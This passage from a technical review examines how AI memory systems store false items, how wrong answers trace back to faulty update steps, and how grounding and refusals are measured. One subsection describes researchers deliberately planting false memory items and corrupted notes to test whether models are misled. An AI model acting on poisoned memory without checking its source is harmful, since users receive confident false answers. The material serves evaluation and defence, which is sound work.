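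The search returns the value of the entry closest in meaning to the query if their cosine similarity is at least 0.6. Otherwise it returns the word "unknown". Some leniency is necessary, since the model may ask for Napoleon's "Birthday" when the database lists a "Birth Date". But a lenient search can also return the value of a different relation. The paper prints a biography of the footballer Ko Itakura by the 382-million-parameter model, which includes these lookups:

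| Relation in the query | Value returned | What the model wrote next |
|---|---|---|
| Birthplace | Yokohama | Yokohama |
| Joined Club Year | Kawasaki Frontale | 2013 |
| First Match as Starter | Uruguay | September |
| Manager Under Whom Became Regular Player | Japan national team | Shinji Ono |

All four lookups returned a value, so a program that checked only for failed lookups would have flagged nothing. But none of the returned values supports the year, the month or the manager's name. The search apparently returned other entries about the player instead of the ones requested, and the model then did not use them.

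Comparing each value with the words after it would catch these three errors. It would miss the biography's statement that Itakura played baseball when he was young, because the model wrote that without a lookup. It would also miss a wrong value that the model copies faithfully. In an example from Feldman and colleagues, a model had to name the director of a film called *The Photo*. The search returned a cinematographer's name, and the model gave that as its answer.

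The model may skip lookups more often in normal use than it did in the FactScore test. For that test, Zhao and colleagues added 5 to the logit of the marker that opens a lookup, which multiplies the odds of a lookup at each point by e⁵, or about 148. Without this change, the model would presumably have written more claims from its weights.

The response to a failed lookup depends on the set-up. In the FactScore test, the system inserted the word "unknown" into the text and the model continued, although it had not been trained for this situation. In the T-REx test, the system let the model complete the sentence without a lookup, because the fact might be common knowledge. The system could still record the failure, but someone who saw only the completed sentence would not know about it.

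Zhao and colleagues inspected 50 T-REx lookups by hand. The query matched an entry exactly in 64% of them, and the database lacked the fact in five (10%). Most of the rest failed because the sentence gave too little context. They don't report how many of the five missing facts produced "unknown" and how many produced a wrong value.

Restricting the model to queries that exist in the database lowered the 382-million-parameter model's FactScore from 31.9% to 23.5%. The restriction would also prevent failed lookups from revealing missing facts, because every query would match a stored fact.

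The error analysis in *Co-LMLM* gives a better idea of how often a failure would serve as a warning. Of 100 PopQA questions, the model got 45 wrong. In 32 of these it queried at the right point but didn't retrieve the answer, usually because the search returned something else. In 12 it never queried the relevant fact, as when it looked up a film's year, genre and director but not the screenwriter, which was what the question asked for. In the remaining one it retrieved the answer but didn't state it. Across the full set of 1,399 questions, forcing a lookup before every answer corrected 101 wrong answers but made 63 correct ones wrong.

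Crespin and colleagues make failed lookups more explicit. Their system identifies the entity in the query, then returns a value only if the database has a triple with that entity and that exact relation. Otherwise, it inserts a failure marker, and the model continues from its weights. To prepare the model for this, they replaced 10% of the lookup results in training with the marker.

The system can therefore label a claim as coming from the database or from the weights. But when a lookup fails, the label doesn't show whether the model recalled the claim or made it up. The model can also send the wrong query and retrieve a genuine fact. On new passages about general knowledge, 9% to 13% of its queries used a different relation from the expected one, though some of these may have been reasonable alternatives.

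Both designs cover only facts that fit a triple, such as a date of birth. An explanation of why Napoleon lost at Waterloo doesn't fit one, so the model would write most of it from its weights. A missing lookup there is normal and gives no reason to suspect a fabrication.

### Larger databases and models

Feldman and colleagues replaced the triples with short pieces of text, each linked to the document it came from, and built a database of up to 2.2 billion entries. Their model writes a single marker instead of a query in words, and the search uses the model's hidden state at that point as the query. The model, which had 360 million parameters and was trained on Wikipedia, answered 21.2% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. An improved version of the original LMLM design answered 5.6%, and an ordinary model answered 0.3%.

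Using a hidden state as the query improves accuracy but makes retrieval harder to check. In Itakura's biography, the query is readable and calls for a year, so anyone can see that "Kawasaki Frontale" is the wrong kind of answer. With a hidden state, a person can still read the returned text and trace its source, but can't read what the query was meant to retrieve.

The largest models of this kind trained from scratch have 3.3 billion parameters. In *Search From the Start*, Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026) inserted search queries and their results into ordinary web text and masked the results during training. Compared with ordinary models trained with the same amount of computation, their models recalled fewer facts without a search and followed the supplied text more closely, even when it was false. In one of their examples, an altered passage gives Einstein's year of birth as 1889 instead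 of 1879. The answers of such a model are easier to predict from the text in its prompt, but they are also more likely to repeat an error in that text.

Part of the advantage may shrink as models get larger. When the same stronger model supplied search queries to both kinds of model, the search-trained ones gave more correct answers at 400 million and 1.4 billion parameters, but the ordinary one gave more at 3.3 billion.

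This training also gives the model little chance to learn what to write when a search finds nothing. Ponkshe and colleagues removed failed and empty searches from the examples that taught their annotator where to search. They then filtered the searches in the full training text by how many words the results shared with the passage that followed. The model therefore saw mostly searches that had found something relevant.

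## HaluMem and MemGuard: memory items that were themselves made up

A lookup can succeed and still return a false item. Suppose Ana once asked an assistant what flats in Lisbon cost, and its memory system recorded "Ana moved to Lisbon in 2024". Months later, the model answers "Ana lives in Lisbon [1]". Item 1 exists, it supports the claim, and changing "Lisbon" to "Porto" in it would change the answer, so the model used it. The claim passes all three checks but is false, because Ana never moved. The memory system fabricated the move when it wrote the item, and the model later repeated it.

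A write error is a false or unsupported item that a system puts into its own memory. BeliefBank made such errors by storing its model's answers. Current agents mostly make them when they condense conversations into short items.

### How agents write their memories

Toma, de Kernier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Downstream QA*, describe a procedure that they say virtually all current memory systems share:

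1. A language model extracts short factual statements from a conversation or document.
2. The system encodes each statement so that it can search by meaning.
3. It looks for existing items that resemble the statement.
4. A language model decides whether the statement is new, updates an item, reinforces one or conflicts with one.
5. The system creates or rewrites items accordingly.

Errors can enter memory whenever a language model rewords or classifies something. In one example from HaluMem, a test of memory systems, a user says that a fascination with parrots has made them reconsider their earlier dislike, but the system stores that the user dislikes parrots. In another, the assistant recalls that the user's health has improved to "Good" and the user replies that it has worsened to "Poor", but the system stores "Good". Repetition can then entrench an error. In the system that Toma and colleagues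 tested, each reinforcing statement raises an item's confidence value by 0.1.

To see how often the fourth step goes wrong, they first wrote down how 30 facts should change over time, then generated documents from these histories and inspected the store after each document. The system made the right decision only 20% of the time. Its scores for the contents of the store and for answering questions differed by 16 percentage points on average. The two can differ because a search can miss a correct item. A capable model can also work out the right answer from outdated items, so a right answer is weak evidence that the store is right.

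### How HaluMem works

In *HaluMem* (first published in November 2025, revised in January 2026), Chen, Niu and colleagues tested extraction, updating and answering separately. They invented 20 users, gave each a profile and a series of life events and changing tastes, and used language models to turn these into long conversations with an assistant. One user, Martin Mark, prefers Labradors until a friend's dog changes his preference to golden retrievers.

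The facts came before the conversations, so the researchers knew what a memory should contain. Their reference list has 14,948 memory points, and they test the answers with 3,467 questions. Eight people checked about half of the conversations and judged 95.7% of the sampled points and questions correct.

Memory accuracy measures how well the conversation supports what a system stored:

memory accuracy = total score of the extracted items ÷ number of extracted items

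GPT-4o compared each item with the conversation and the reference points. It gave 2 if they supported all of the item, 1 if only part of it, and 0 if none of it. The percentages imply that these scores were halved to 1, ½ and 0 and then averaged. If a system stored one fully supported item about Ana, one partly supported item and one unsupported item, its memory accuracy would be (1 + ½ + 0) ÷ 3 = 50%.

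The conversations also contain 2,648 distractors, which are false details that the assistant mentions and the user doesn't confirm. For example, the assistant might remark that Ana plays the saxophone, and Ana might simply move on to her next question. False memory resistance is the share of these details that the system leaves out:

false memory resistance = distractors not stored ÷ all distractors

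### Six memory systems

Chen and colleagues tested six systems, with GPT-4o writing the answers from the retrieved items. In the main version of the test, each user's conversations came to about 160,000 tokens:

| System | Reference points captured | Memory accuracy | False memory resistance | Updates correct | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 25.5% | 53.0% |
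| Mem0-Graph | 43.3% | 61.9% | 55.7% | 24.5% | 54.7% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 32.3% | 80.8% | 5.2% | 35.3% |
| MemOS | 74.1% | 59.6% | 44.9% | 62.1% | 67.2% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 60.8% | 51.8% | 16.4% | 54.1% |
| Zep | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | 47.3% | 55.5% |

Memory accuracy was below 62% for every system measured, and answer accuracy was below 70% for all six. Partly supported items get half marks, so a memory accuracy of 60% could mean that anywhere from 0% to 40% of items were wholly unsupported, and that 40% to 80% contained at least one unsupported detail.

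Most of the unsupported material was in items that the reference list didn't cover. Of the 16,291 items Mem0 stored, the 10,556 about matters on the list scored 86.3%. For the overall figure to be 60.9%, the other 5,735 must have averaged about 14%. The same calculation gives between 4% and 15% for the other systems. Some of these items may be sound, since GPT-4o compared each one with a single conversation, and an item that correctly drew on an earlier conversation could look unsupported. Still, an answer based on an incidental detail in the store seems much riskier than one based on a major fact about the user.

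A high score for false memory resistance can be misleading, because a system that stored nothing would score 100%. Memobase had the highest resistance but captured only about a seventh of the reference points. MemOS captured the most reference points but also stored more than half of the distractors. In a longer version of the test, which added irrelevant conversations until each user had about a million tokens, Mem0's resistance rose to 87.7%, but it captured only 3.2% of the reference points.

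When a fact changed, the systems seldom wrote a wrong update (at most 1.2% of cases). More often they failed to record the change properly, with omission rates from 37% for MemOS to 94% for Memobase. If a system misses that Martin changed his mind, the old item about Labradors stays in the store and still supports an outdated answer.

The questions behind the answer scores include 828 about details the users never mentioned, where the correct response is to say the answer is unknown. A system that always declined to answer could therefore score about 24%, only about 11 points below Memobase's 35.3%. Between 15% and 30% of all answers contained fabricated or incorrect information.

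GPT-4o both wrote the answers and graded every stage. HaluMem also has a conflict of interest, because six of its nine authors work at MemTensor, which develops MemOS, the system that answered best. The paper does report an unfavourable result for MemOS, which had the lowest false memory resistance of the systems measured. *Route to Remember* (November 2026) still used HaluMem as its main benchmark, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge.

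### Where wrong answers began

Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *MEMGUARD*, argue that many errors come from mixing different kinds of memory. In their example, a store could hold three items about ibuprofen:

- Ibuprofen can trigger symptoms in people with asthma.
- The user's friend took ibuprofen for a headache and felt better.
- For headaches, recommend common over-the-counter painkillers.

The system might generalize from the friend's experience, store "Ibuprofen is effective for headaches", and leave out the warning about asthma. Or it might store all three items correctly but rank the friend's story and the general recommendation above the warning when the user asks whether to take ibuprofen. Either way, the model may recommend the drug to someone with asthma, and a person checking the answer would find a stored item that seems to support it.

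To find out where errors begin, Ha and colleagues sampled 300 wrong answers by existing memory systems on LoCoMo, the benchmark of long conversations on which Singh tested Nous. GPT-5.2 sorted the errors in stages. If the conversation contained the right answer, it asked:

1. Could the model have derived the answer from the retrieved items? If so, the fault was in the selection of items or in the model's reasoning.
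2. If not, was the answer elsewhere in the store? If so, retrieval had missed it.
3. If not, the system had failed to write it down, or had written it down wrongly.

By this procedure, 63.8% of these errors began at retrieval.

The other errors were made-up answers to questions that the conversation didn't answer, where the model should have abstained. For each one, GPT-5.2 first looked for any item in the store that could plausibly have led to the answer. If it found one, it classed the case as a write error. If it didn't, it considered the retrieved items and then the answering model. With this procedure, it classed 97.7% of the made-up answers as write errors.

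The order of the steps inflates that figure. Retrieved items come from the store, so any item that could have indicated a retrieval error had already counted as a write error. In one of the paper's examples, the store correctly records that the user mentioned managing a chronic condition, and the model answers that the user takes metformin every day. The paper defines this as a retrieval-stage error, in which the model infers too much from weak evidence. But the first step would trace the answer to the stored item and class the error as a write error, even though the item is true.

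The 97.7% is therefore better read as the share of made-up answers for which the store contained a plausible source. It doesn't show that the model used that source, because nobody removed it from the store and asked the model again.

Human reviewers agreed with 93% of the detailed labels. This suggests that GPT-5.2 applied the categories well, but high agreement doesn't correct for the order of the steps. Some of the 300 answers may have been right. *Ground Truth First* (2026) cites an audit that found 99 faulty entries among the 1,540 in LoCoMo's answer key (6.4%). Correct answers marked wrong because of a faulty key are counted as errors, so they could make up more than 6.4% of an error sample.

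Even with these reservations, the result is a warning for anyone who checks answers by searching the store, because a search for something related to a made-up answer will almost always succeed. A strict test of support would still reject the metformin answer, since the drug doesn't follow from "a chronic condition", but it would accept an answer that repeats a made-up item in the store.

### Keeping events apart from facts

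MemGuard, built by Ha and colleagues, has one store for stable facts, one for events, and one for habits and routines. A language model splits each conversation into single statements and assigns each to one store. The system compares a new statement only with items of the same type, so a friend's experience with ibuprofen can't overwrite a warning about asthma. Links record how items in different stores are related.

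For each question, the model estimates how useful each type of memory will be and divides the number of items it can retrieve in proportion. With a limit of 20 items and weights of 0.6 for facts, 0.3 for events and 0.1 for habits, it would retrieve 12 facts, 6 events and 2 habits. It then follows the links to related items and keeps the 20 best results.

On HaluMem, MemGuard scored 89.5% for memory accuracy, and the best earlier system scored 61.9%. But MemGuard ran on GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-4.1 as the judge, while the earlier systems' results used GPT-4o for both. When Ha and colleagues ran MemGuard with GPT-4o on a random fifth of the data, it scored 74.5%. This cut the lead from about 28 points to 13, so the different models may explain much of the original gap, though the smaller sample may also have contributed to the drop.

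Despite its cleaner store, MemGuard answered fewer questions correctly than MemOS. It got 59.5% right, or 63.4% with GPT-4o, while MemOS got 67.2%. Slightly more of MemGuard's answers contained fabricated or incorrect information, 16.3% against 15.2% for MemOS. Ha and colleagues point out that MemGuard doesn't control what the model writes once it has the memory items.

MemGuard did better at abstaining. On LoCoMo's unanswerable questions, it scored 89.5% with GPT-4o-mini, while A-Mem, the only other system with a result, scored 68.8%. Retrieving more items raised MemGuard's average accuracy across LoCoMo but made it worse at abstaining, presumably because a larger selection is more likely to include something that resembles an answer.

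Separating the stores also has drawbacks. On another benchmark, PerLTQA, separation alone lowered accuracy from 76.3% to 69.7%, and adding the weighting and the links raised it to 79.4%. Writing ten items took 17.8 seconds on average, compared with 0.2 seconds for MemOS.

MemGuard might correctly store Ana's question about flats as an event rather than as a fact about where she lives. But if the model did infer a move, no later step is designed to catch the error. MemGuard goes over each conversation a second time to find facts that the first pass missed, but it doesn't test whether the facts already extracted have support. Ha and colleagues also don't report false memory resistance, so it is unclear how often MemGuard stores the assistant's mistakes.

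### False memories planted on purpose

Researchers can also write the false item themselves, so they know in advance that it is false. *HEAMS* (2026), a set of tests for agent memories, includes one that puts an attacker's false items directly in the store to see whether they influence later answers. This tests the effect of a false item but not whether the system would have written it itself.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, tested whether a model checks what its memory tells it. They gave Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, 30 questions and access to a searchable archive of the original records. In one condition, the prompt also contained a correct note of about 50 words that was enough to answer the question. In another, the note had a single false detail that led to a wrong answer, such as a changed value or name. The researchers ran each question three times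 in each condition:

| Note in the prompt | Correct answers | Runs that searched the archive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1% | 100% |
| Correct | 95.6% | 72.2% |
| Corrupted | 10.0% | 65.6% |

The model searched slightly less often when the note was false, but the difference was only six runs out of 90 and could easily be chance. The notes looked alike, so the model often could not tell whether a note was false before it searched. More importantly, it relied on a false note without searching in about a third of the runs, and it never answered correctly in those runs.

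When the note was corrupted, the model searched the archive in 59 runs and answered correctly in nine of them, about 15%. It was never right without searching. Even without a misleading note, it was poor at finding answers in the archive: it searched every time and was right in only 21.1% of runs. A stronger model might recover more often.

Wang and colleagues also tested versions of the model that they had trained to complete online shopping tasks despite misleading instructions. With corrupted notes, these versions searched in 72% to 74% of runs and answered correctly in 13% to 14%. That is an improvement of three or four correct answers in 90 runs, too few to show that the training transfers to memory. With correct notes, they still scored above 92%.

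One question was about the entries under "Related Links" on a page in ServiceNow, a business software product. The corrupted note replaced one entry with another item from the software, and the original model copied that item into its answer. Only the archive showed that the replacement was wrong.

### From the item back to the conversation

A check that looks only at the memory store will therefore pass a fabrication as supported if the system has saved it there. Catching it requires comparing the item with the conversation it came from, as GPT-4o did for HaluMem. In Ana's case, the comparison would show that she had asked about the price of flats but had never mentioned moving.

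The comparison also has to consider who said what. GPT-4o's instructions for scoring memory accuracy let anything in the dialogue count as support, whether the user or the assistant said it. If GPT-4o followed them literally, it would give full marks to "Ana plays the saxophone" when the assistant had said so and Ana had ignored it. The error would show up only in the false memory resistance score. An item about a user needs support from something the user said or confirmed, so its provenance should record the speaker as well as the conversation.

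Some memory systems make it easier than others to compare an item with its source. MemGuard's instructions require each item to include the date of the conversation that mentioned the fact, which helps a checker find that conversation. Zep had no function that returned all the items from a given conversation, so HaluMem's results don't include extraction scores for it. Comparing an item with its source can show that the item is unfounded, but finding the operation that introduced the error requires a log of what the system did.

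## MemTrace: following a wrong answer back to the step that caused it

A memory system's log is usually too long to read. In *MEMTRACE*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recorded four memory systems processing long conversations, and each produced logs of more than a million tokens. Connections are also hard to see in a log ordered by time, because an update in May and the wrong answer it causes in September may be thousands of entries apart. The paper's method, MemTrace, links each piece of data to the steps that produced and used it. A language model then follows the links back to the step where the error began.

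### A graph of data and operations

Developers record the links by adding tracing statements to the memory system's source code. When the system runs, the statements produce an execution graph, *G* = (*V*, *O*, *E*). The variables *V* are pieces of data, such as a user's message, a memory item or a prompt. The operations *O* are steps, such as a search or a call to a language model. The arrows *E* run from each variable to the operations that read it, and from each operation to the variables it produces. When an operation rewrites a memory item, the graph keeps both versions. The graphs averaged about 2,260 nodes and 3,610 arrows.

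Several steps may have gone wrong before a bad answer, so Deng and colleagues define the one to look for, the earliest decisive faulty operation. An operation qualifies if it meets three conditions:

1. It did its job wrongly.
2. Every operation upstream of it, meaning those whose results it depended on, worked correctly.
3. The answer would have been right if this operation had produced the correct output and everything downstream had then worked perfectly.

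If several operations qualify, the one that ran first is the target.

Nobody tests the third condition. Rerunning everything after an early step would take a great deal of computation, and a later step might fail anyway. The annotators and MemTrace instead infer from the graph what would have happened, whereas ContextCite measures the effect of removing an item.

The definition also assumes a single cause. If an answer needs two items and unrelated errors have corrupted both, correcting only one won't fix the answer, so no single operation meets the definition. Deng and colleagues outline an extension to sets of operations but haven't built it.

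### An overwritten preference

Suppose Ana tells her assistant in March that she always wants a window seat on trains. In May, she mentions that she has booked an aisle seat for her mother. In September, she asks the assistant which seat she prefers, and it says the aisle.

| Operation | Input | Output | Did it work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract (March) | Ana's message about window seats | "Ana prefers window seats" | Yes |
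| Update (May) | That item and the message about her mother | "Ana prefers aisle seats" | No |
| Retrieve (September) | Ana's question and the store | "Ana prefers aisle seats" | Yes |
| Answer (September) | Ana's question and the retrieved item | "You prefer aisle seats [1]" | Yes, given the item |

Someone who checks the answer against the store will find that the item exists, supports the claim and was used.

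MemTrace starts with a list of variables to explore. The list contains the question and up to eight messages, found by searching the conversation for the question and the correct answer together. MemTrace then takes the earliest variable on the list, here the message from March, and examines the operations that involve it. The extraction was correct, so MemTrace adds the extracted item to the list and examines what happened to it next.

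This leads to the update in May, which wrongly recorded a booking for Ana's mother as a change in Ana's own taste. The search ends there because every earlier step was correct and keeping "window" would have led to the right answer. The answering model didn't cause the error, because its answer matched the item.

An update can also remove the evidence for a true answer. In Mem0, one of the systems tested, an item recorded that a user's new tennis racket came from a sports store downtown. An update changed the item to a note about improving at tennis with a new racket and dropped the place of purchase.

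### How often MemTrace finds the step

Deng and colleagues ran the four systems on conversations from three existing benchmarks and collected 1,514 answers marked wrong. Annotators from the team checked these in random order until they had 40 real failures for each system, or 160 in total. They set aside 67 cases in which the benchmark's question or answer key was faulty, and three in which the automatic judge had rejected an acceptable answer. The memory system was therefore not at fault in about 30% of the cases they examined.

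Three annotators labelled each failure independently. Pairs of annotators disagreed between 3% and 46% of the time, so the right label is sometimes debatable.

Deng and colleagues also tested a search variant, which drops the arrows and lets the model search the text of all the operations for keywords. With GPT-5.4 as the model, the results were:

| Memory system | Error type right | Faulty operation found | Faulty operation found by the search variant |
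|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation kept in the prompt | 20.0% | 20.0% | 7.5% |
| Retrieval of stored passages | 72.5% | 65.8% | 87.5% |
| Mem0 | 70.0% | 59.2% | 55.0% |
| EverMemOS | 55.0% | 7.5% | 35.0% |
| All four | 54.4% | 38.1% | 46.3% |

The error types include failing to extract a fact, updating the memory incorrectly, failing to retrieve the right items, and responding wrongly even with the right items. The system that retrieves stored passages was an easy case because it keeps the original text, so it can fail only at retrieval or in the response.

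These two late stages also suit the search variant, because the model tends to search for words from the correct answer and go straight to the end of the process. That works when the error is there, but a false memory item arises earlier. Mem0 extracts and rewrites items, so it is the more relevant case for write errors, and following the arrows did slightly better on it.

With a simpler method, GPT-5.4 read the last 600,000 tokens of the log in one go and found the faulty operation in 18.8% of cases. MemTrace found it in 38.1% of cases with GPT-5.4 but only 14.2% with the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, so models newer than GPT-5.4 would probably do better.

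With GPT-5.4, MemTrace used about 1.9 million tokens and four minutes per failure. The search variant used about 300,000 tokens and one minute. Either is feasible for investigating a complaint, but running it on every reply would take a lot of tokens and time.

Imperfect diagnoses can still help developers. Deng and colleagues used MemTrace to decide which of Mem0's prompts to rewrite, and accuracy on new conversations rose from 59.1% to 66.7%. When they rewrote all the prompts without locating the faulty steps, accuracy fell to 44.7%.

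### When nobody knows the correct answer

To use MemTrace, you need to know that an answer is wrong and what the right answer would have been. Someone checking a live reply usually knows neither, so the method suits cases where the user supplies the correction, as when Ana replies that she prefers the window.

The search for relevant messages is the only part of the method that Deng and colleagues tested without the correct answer. The search found 70.3% of the messages that the benchmarks list as evidence when it used the question and the correct answer, 62.2% when it used the question and the system's wrong answer, and 59.5% when it used the question alone.

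MemTrace also leaves out questions that the conversation doesn't answer, because they have no source messages to trace. The benchmark therefore includes false items that a system wrote into its store, but not the case where a user asks for a name nobody mentioned and the model invents one.

### Checking claims against the original conversation

A checker doesn't need the correct answer if it can compare each claim in a reply with what people actually said. In *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) checked four memory systems this way, including their own, QEMem. They took 240 questions from LoCoMo that Claude Opus 4.5 had answered using each system. For each question, they gathered passages from the original conversation, and a separate run of the same model judged every factual claim against them. If the judge found no evidence for a claim, the researchers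 searched the conversation again before labeling it.

An answer counts as fully grounded if the conversation supports every checkable claim in it, including claims in any explanation the model adds.

| System | Claims supported | Claims per answer | Answers fully grounded | Answers that contradict the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEMORI | 91.2% | 4.90 | 62.2% | 14.3% |
| SimpleMem | 93.3% | 2.38 | 82.3% | 2.4% |
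| MemR³ | 92.5% | 5.75 | 66.4% | 17.7% |
| QEMem | 89.6% | 2.73 | 77.7% | 4.6% |

The share of supported claims is similar for all four systems, but the share of fully grounded answers varies by 20 percentage points, mostly because the systems differ in how many claims they make per answer. If each of NEMORI's claims independently had a 91.2% chance of being supported, an answer with 4.9 claims would have a 0.912^4.9, or about 64%, chance of being fully grounded. The same calculation gives 85% for SimpleMem, 64% for MemR³ and 74% for QEMem, all within four points of the measured rates. When Li and colleagues counted only the claims that made up the final answer, the four systems scored between 75.8% and 82.3%, and the differences were not statistically significant.

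Of QEMem's answers, 17.9% were correct but not fully grounded, and another 4.5% were fully grounded but incorrect. "You prefer window seats, as you told me in April" would be in the first group if the preference is right but the month is wrong. If Ana has mentioned three cities she wants to visit and the answer lists only two, it would be in the second group, because the conversation supports both cities but the answer is incomplete.

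This check would catch the claim about aisle seats, which the store supports and the conversation contradicts. But it's harder to run on a live reply than in the experiment, where the passages included those LoCoMo's annotators had marked as evidence. A live checker would have to search for them. The judge also makes mistakes. Li and colleagues inspected 29 disputed judgments by hand and found nine wrong, so small differences between systems mean little.

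A grounded claim can still be false if the record of the conversation is wrong. *REMORA* (Jawaid, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for people with memory loss that records speech, with consent, and answers questions about it later. In tests on public recordings, its speech recognition errors rose from 5.7% of words in clean speech to 10.6% in heavy noise, and nearly all were wrong words rather than missing ones. If the transcript has "fifty milligrams" where a doctor said "fifteen", every later check against it will confirm the wrong dose.

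Jawaid and colleagues suggest that users who doubt an answer can read the original wording, which the system keeps beside its summary. But that wording is the transcript, which contains the same mistake, so users would need the audio to check the answer.

### Pointers from items to their sources

Finding the right passage is easier if each memory item carries a pointer to it. Deng and colleagues tested how much this kind of information could help by giving MemTrace the messages that the benchmarks list as evidence. On the three systems that don't keep the conversation in the prompt, MemTrace with GPT-5.4 found 44.2% of the faulty operations without these messages and 54.2% with them. It also used over a third fewer tokens when it had the messages.

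In REMORA's design, every record contains the time, the speaker, the original words, a summary, the people and things mentioned, numbers for searching by meaning, and a pointer to the source. The system uses the pointer to show the answer with the conversation it came from. In the version that was built, the pointer identifies the conversation but not the passage, so the user may have to read a long transcript to check one sentence.

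In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang and colleagues set out what a system should record whenever it writes a memory item. For the item about aisle seats, the entries might be:

| Metadata | Entry for "Ana prefers aisle seats" |
|---|---|
| Type of source | Conversation with the user |
| Supporting evidence | Ana's message about a seat for her mother |
| Time | 12 May |
| Author | The memory system |
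| Operation | Update |
| Confidence value | 0.9 |
| Update history | Before 12 May: "Ana prefers window seats" |

With this information, a person could spot the error in seconds without an execution graph. Wang and colleagues also recommend that the system mark whether each item is a raw observation, an extracted fact, an inference or a revision, and whether its evidence is still valid. For each retrieval, they recommend recording the query, the items it returned, and the claims and later memory items those items influenced. If Ana then corrected the item, the system could find everything that depended on it.

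Software can log some of these entries automatically, such as the time and the message that the update step received. Someone still has to judge support and test for influence afterwards.

Wang and colleagues compared seven memory systems, including Mem0, using the systems' published descriptions. All seven had at least partial support for tracing what they wrote and retrieved. None had full support for handling conflicts between items or for checking items against their evidence. Wang and colleagues also found no reported protection against later changes to the records in the logging systems they reviewed. This matters if the company that keeps the log makes the product that made the mistake.

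A valid reference doesn't guarantee that the memory supports the claim, as QEMem's results show. For each question, QEMem writes short evidence cards, each with a claim, a quotation and a reference to the memory it came from. With Claude Opus 4.5, every reference led to a real record, and 97.7% of the quotations matched their source apart from small differences in formatting. But Li and colleagues estimate that the source fully supported only 67% of the claims. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the estimate was 60%.

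Claims that had no support or that the source contradicted made up only about 1%. The rest had the main fact right but added something, often a date. In a separate check of dates based on "yesterday" or "last night", Opus agreed with a simple calendar rule 80.7% of the time and Haiku 62.4%. Some cards also quoted a summary that the memory system had written earlier, so even a perfect match doesn't show that anyone said those words.

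### Measuring refusals

If no record supports an answer, the system should say that it doesn't know. QEMem declined to answer only 0.7% of the questions, compared with 4.3% to 7.1% for the other three systems. Li and colleagues present this as a strength, and it is one on their test, which excluded the questions designed to have no answer. But the rate is low partly because, when the model declines, QEMem asks again with the instruction "Do not abstain: answer with the memory that best matches the question". If Ana asked for the name of a dog she had never mentioned, this instruction would encourage the model to pick another name from her memory.

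REMORA, by contrast, is supposed to answer only from the records it retrieves, cite them, and otherwise report that the memory is not available. But the current version has no minimum score for its search, so it always returns the closest records, even when they match poorly. Whether REMORA refuses therefore depends on the language model detecting that the records don't answer the question. Jawaid and colleagues say a minimum score is the first improvement they would make.

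To measure refusals, they wrote 25 conversations and 250 questions, 70 of which ask about something that the conversation doesn't contain. Each response falls into one of four groups:

| | System answers | System declines |
|---|---|---|
| A memory supports an answer (180 questions) | Correct, if the answer is right | Mistaken refusal |
| No memory supports an answer (70 questions) | Fabrication | Correct refusal |

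Both kinds of error need their own rate, since a system that declined every question would never fabricate anything.

Jawaid and colleagues have released the questions and the software for scoring them, but they have no results yet for refusals, grounding or retrieval. They also tested the assistant with ten people who had memory difficulties. Every session included a question about something the assistant had never recorded, but they don't report how often it declined to answer.

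The 70 unanswerable questions may also be too easy. Jawaid and colleagues made sure none of them names a person or thing from the conversation, so a system could decline simply because nothing matches. A question about the name of Ana's sister's husband would be harder to decline, because the store contains an item about her sister.
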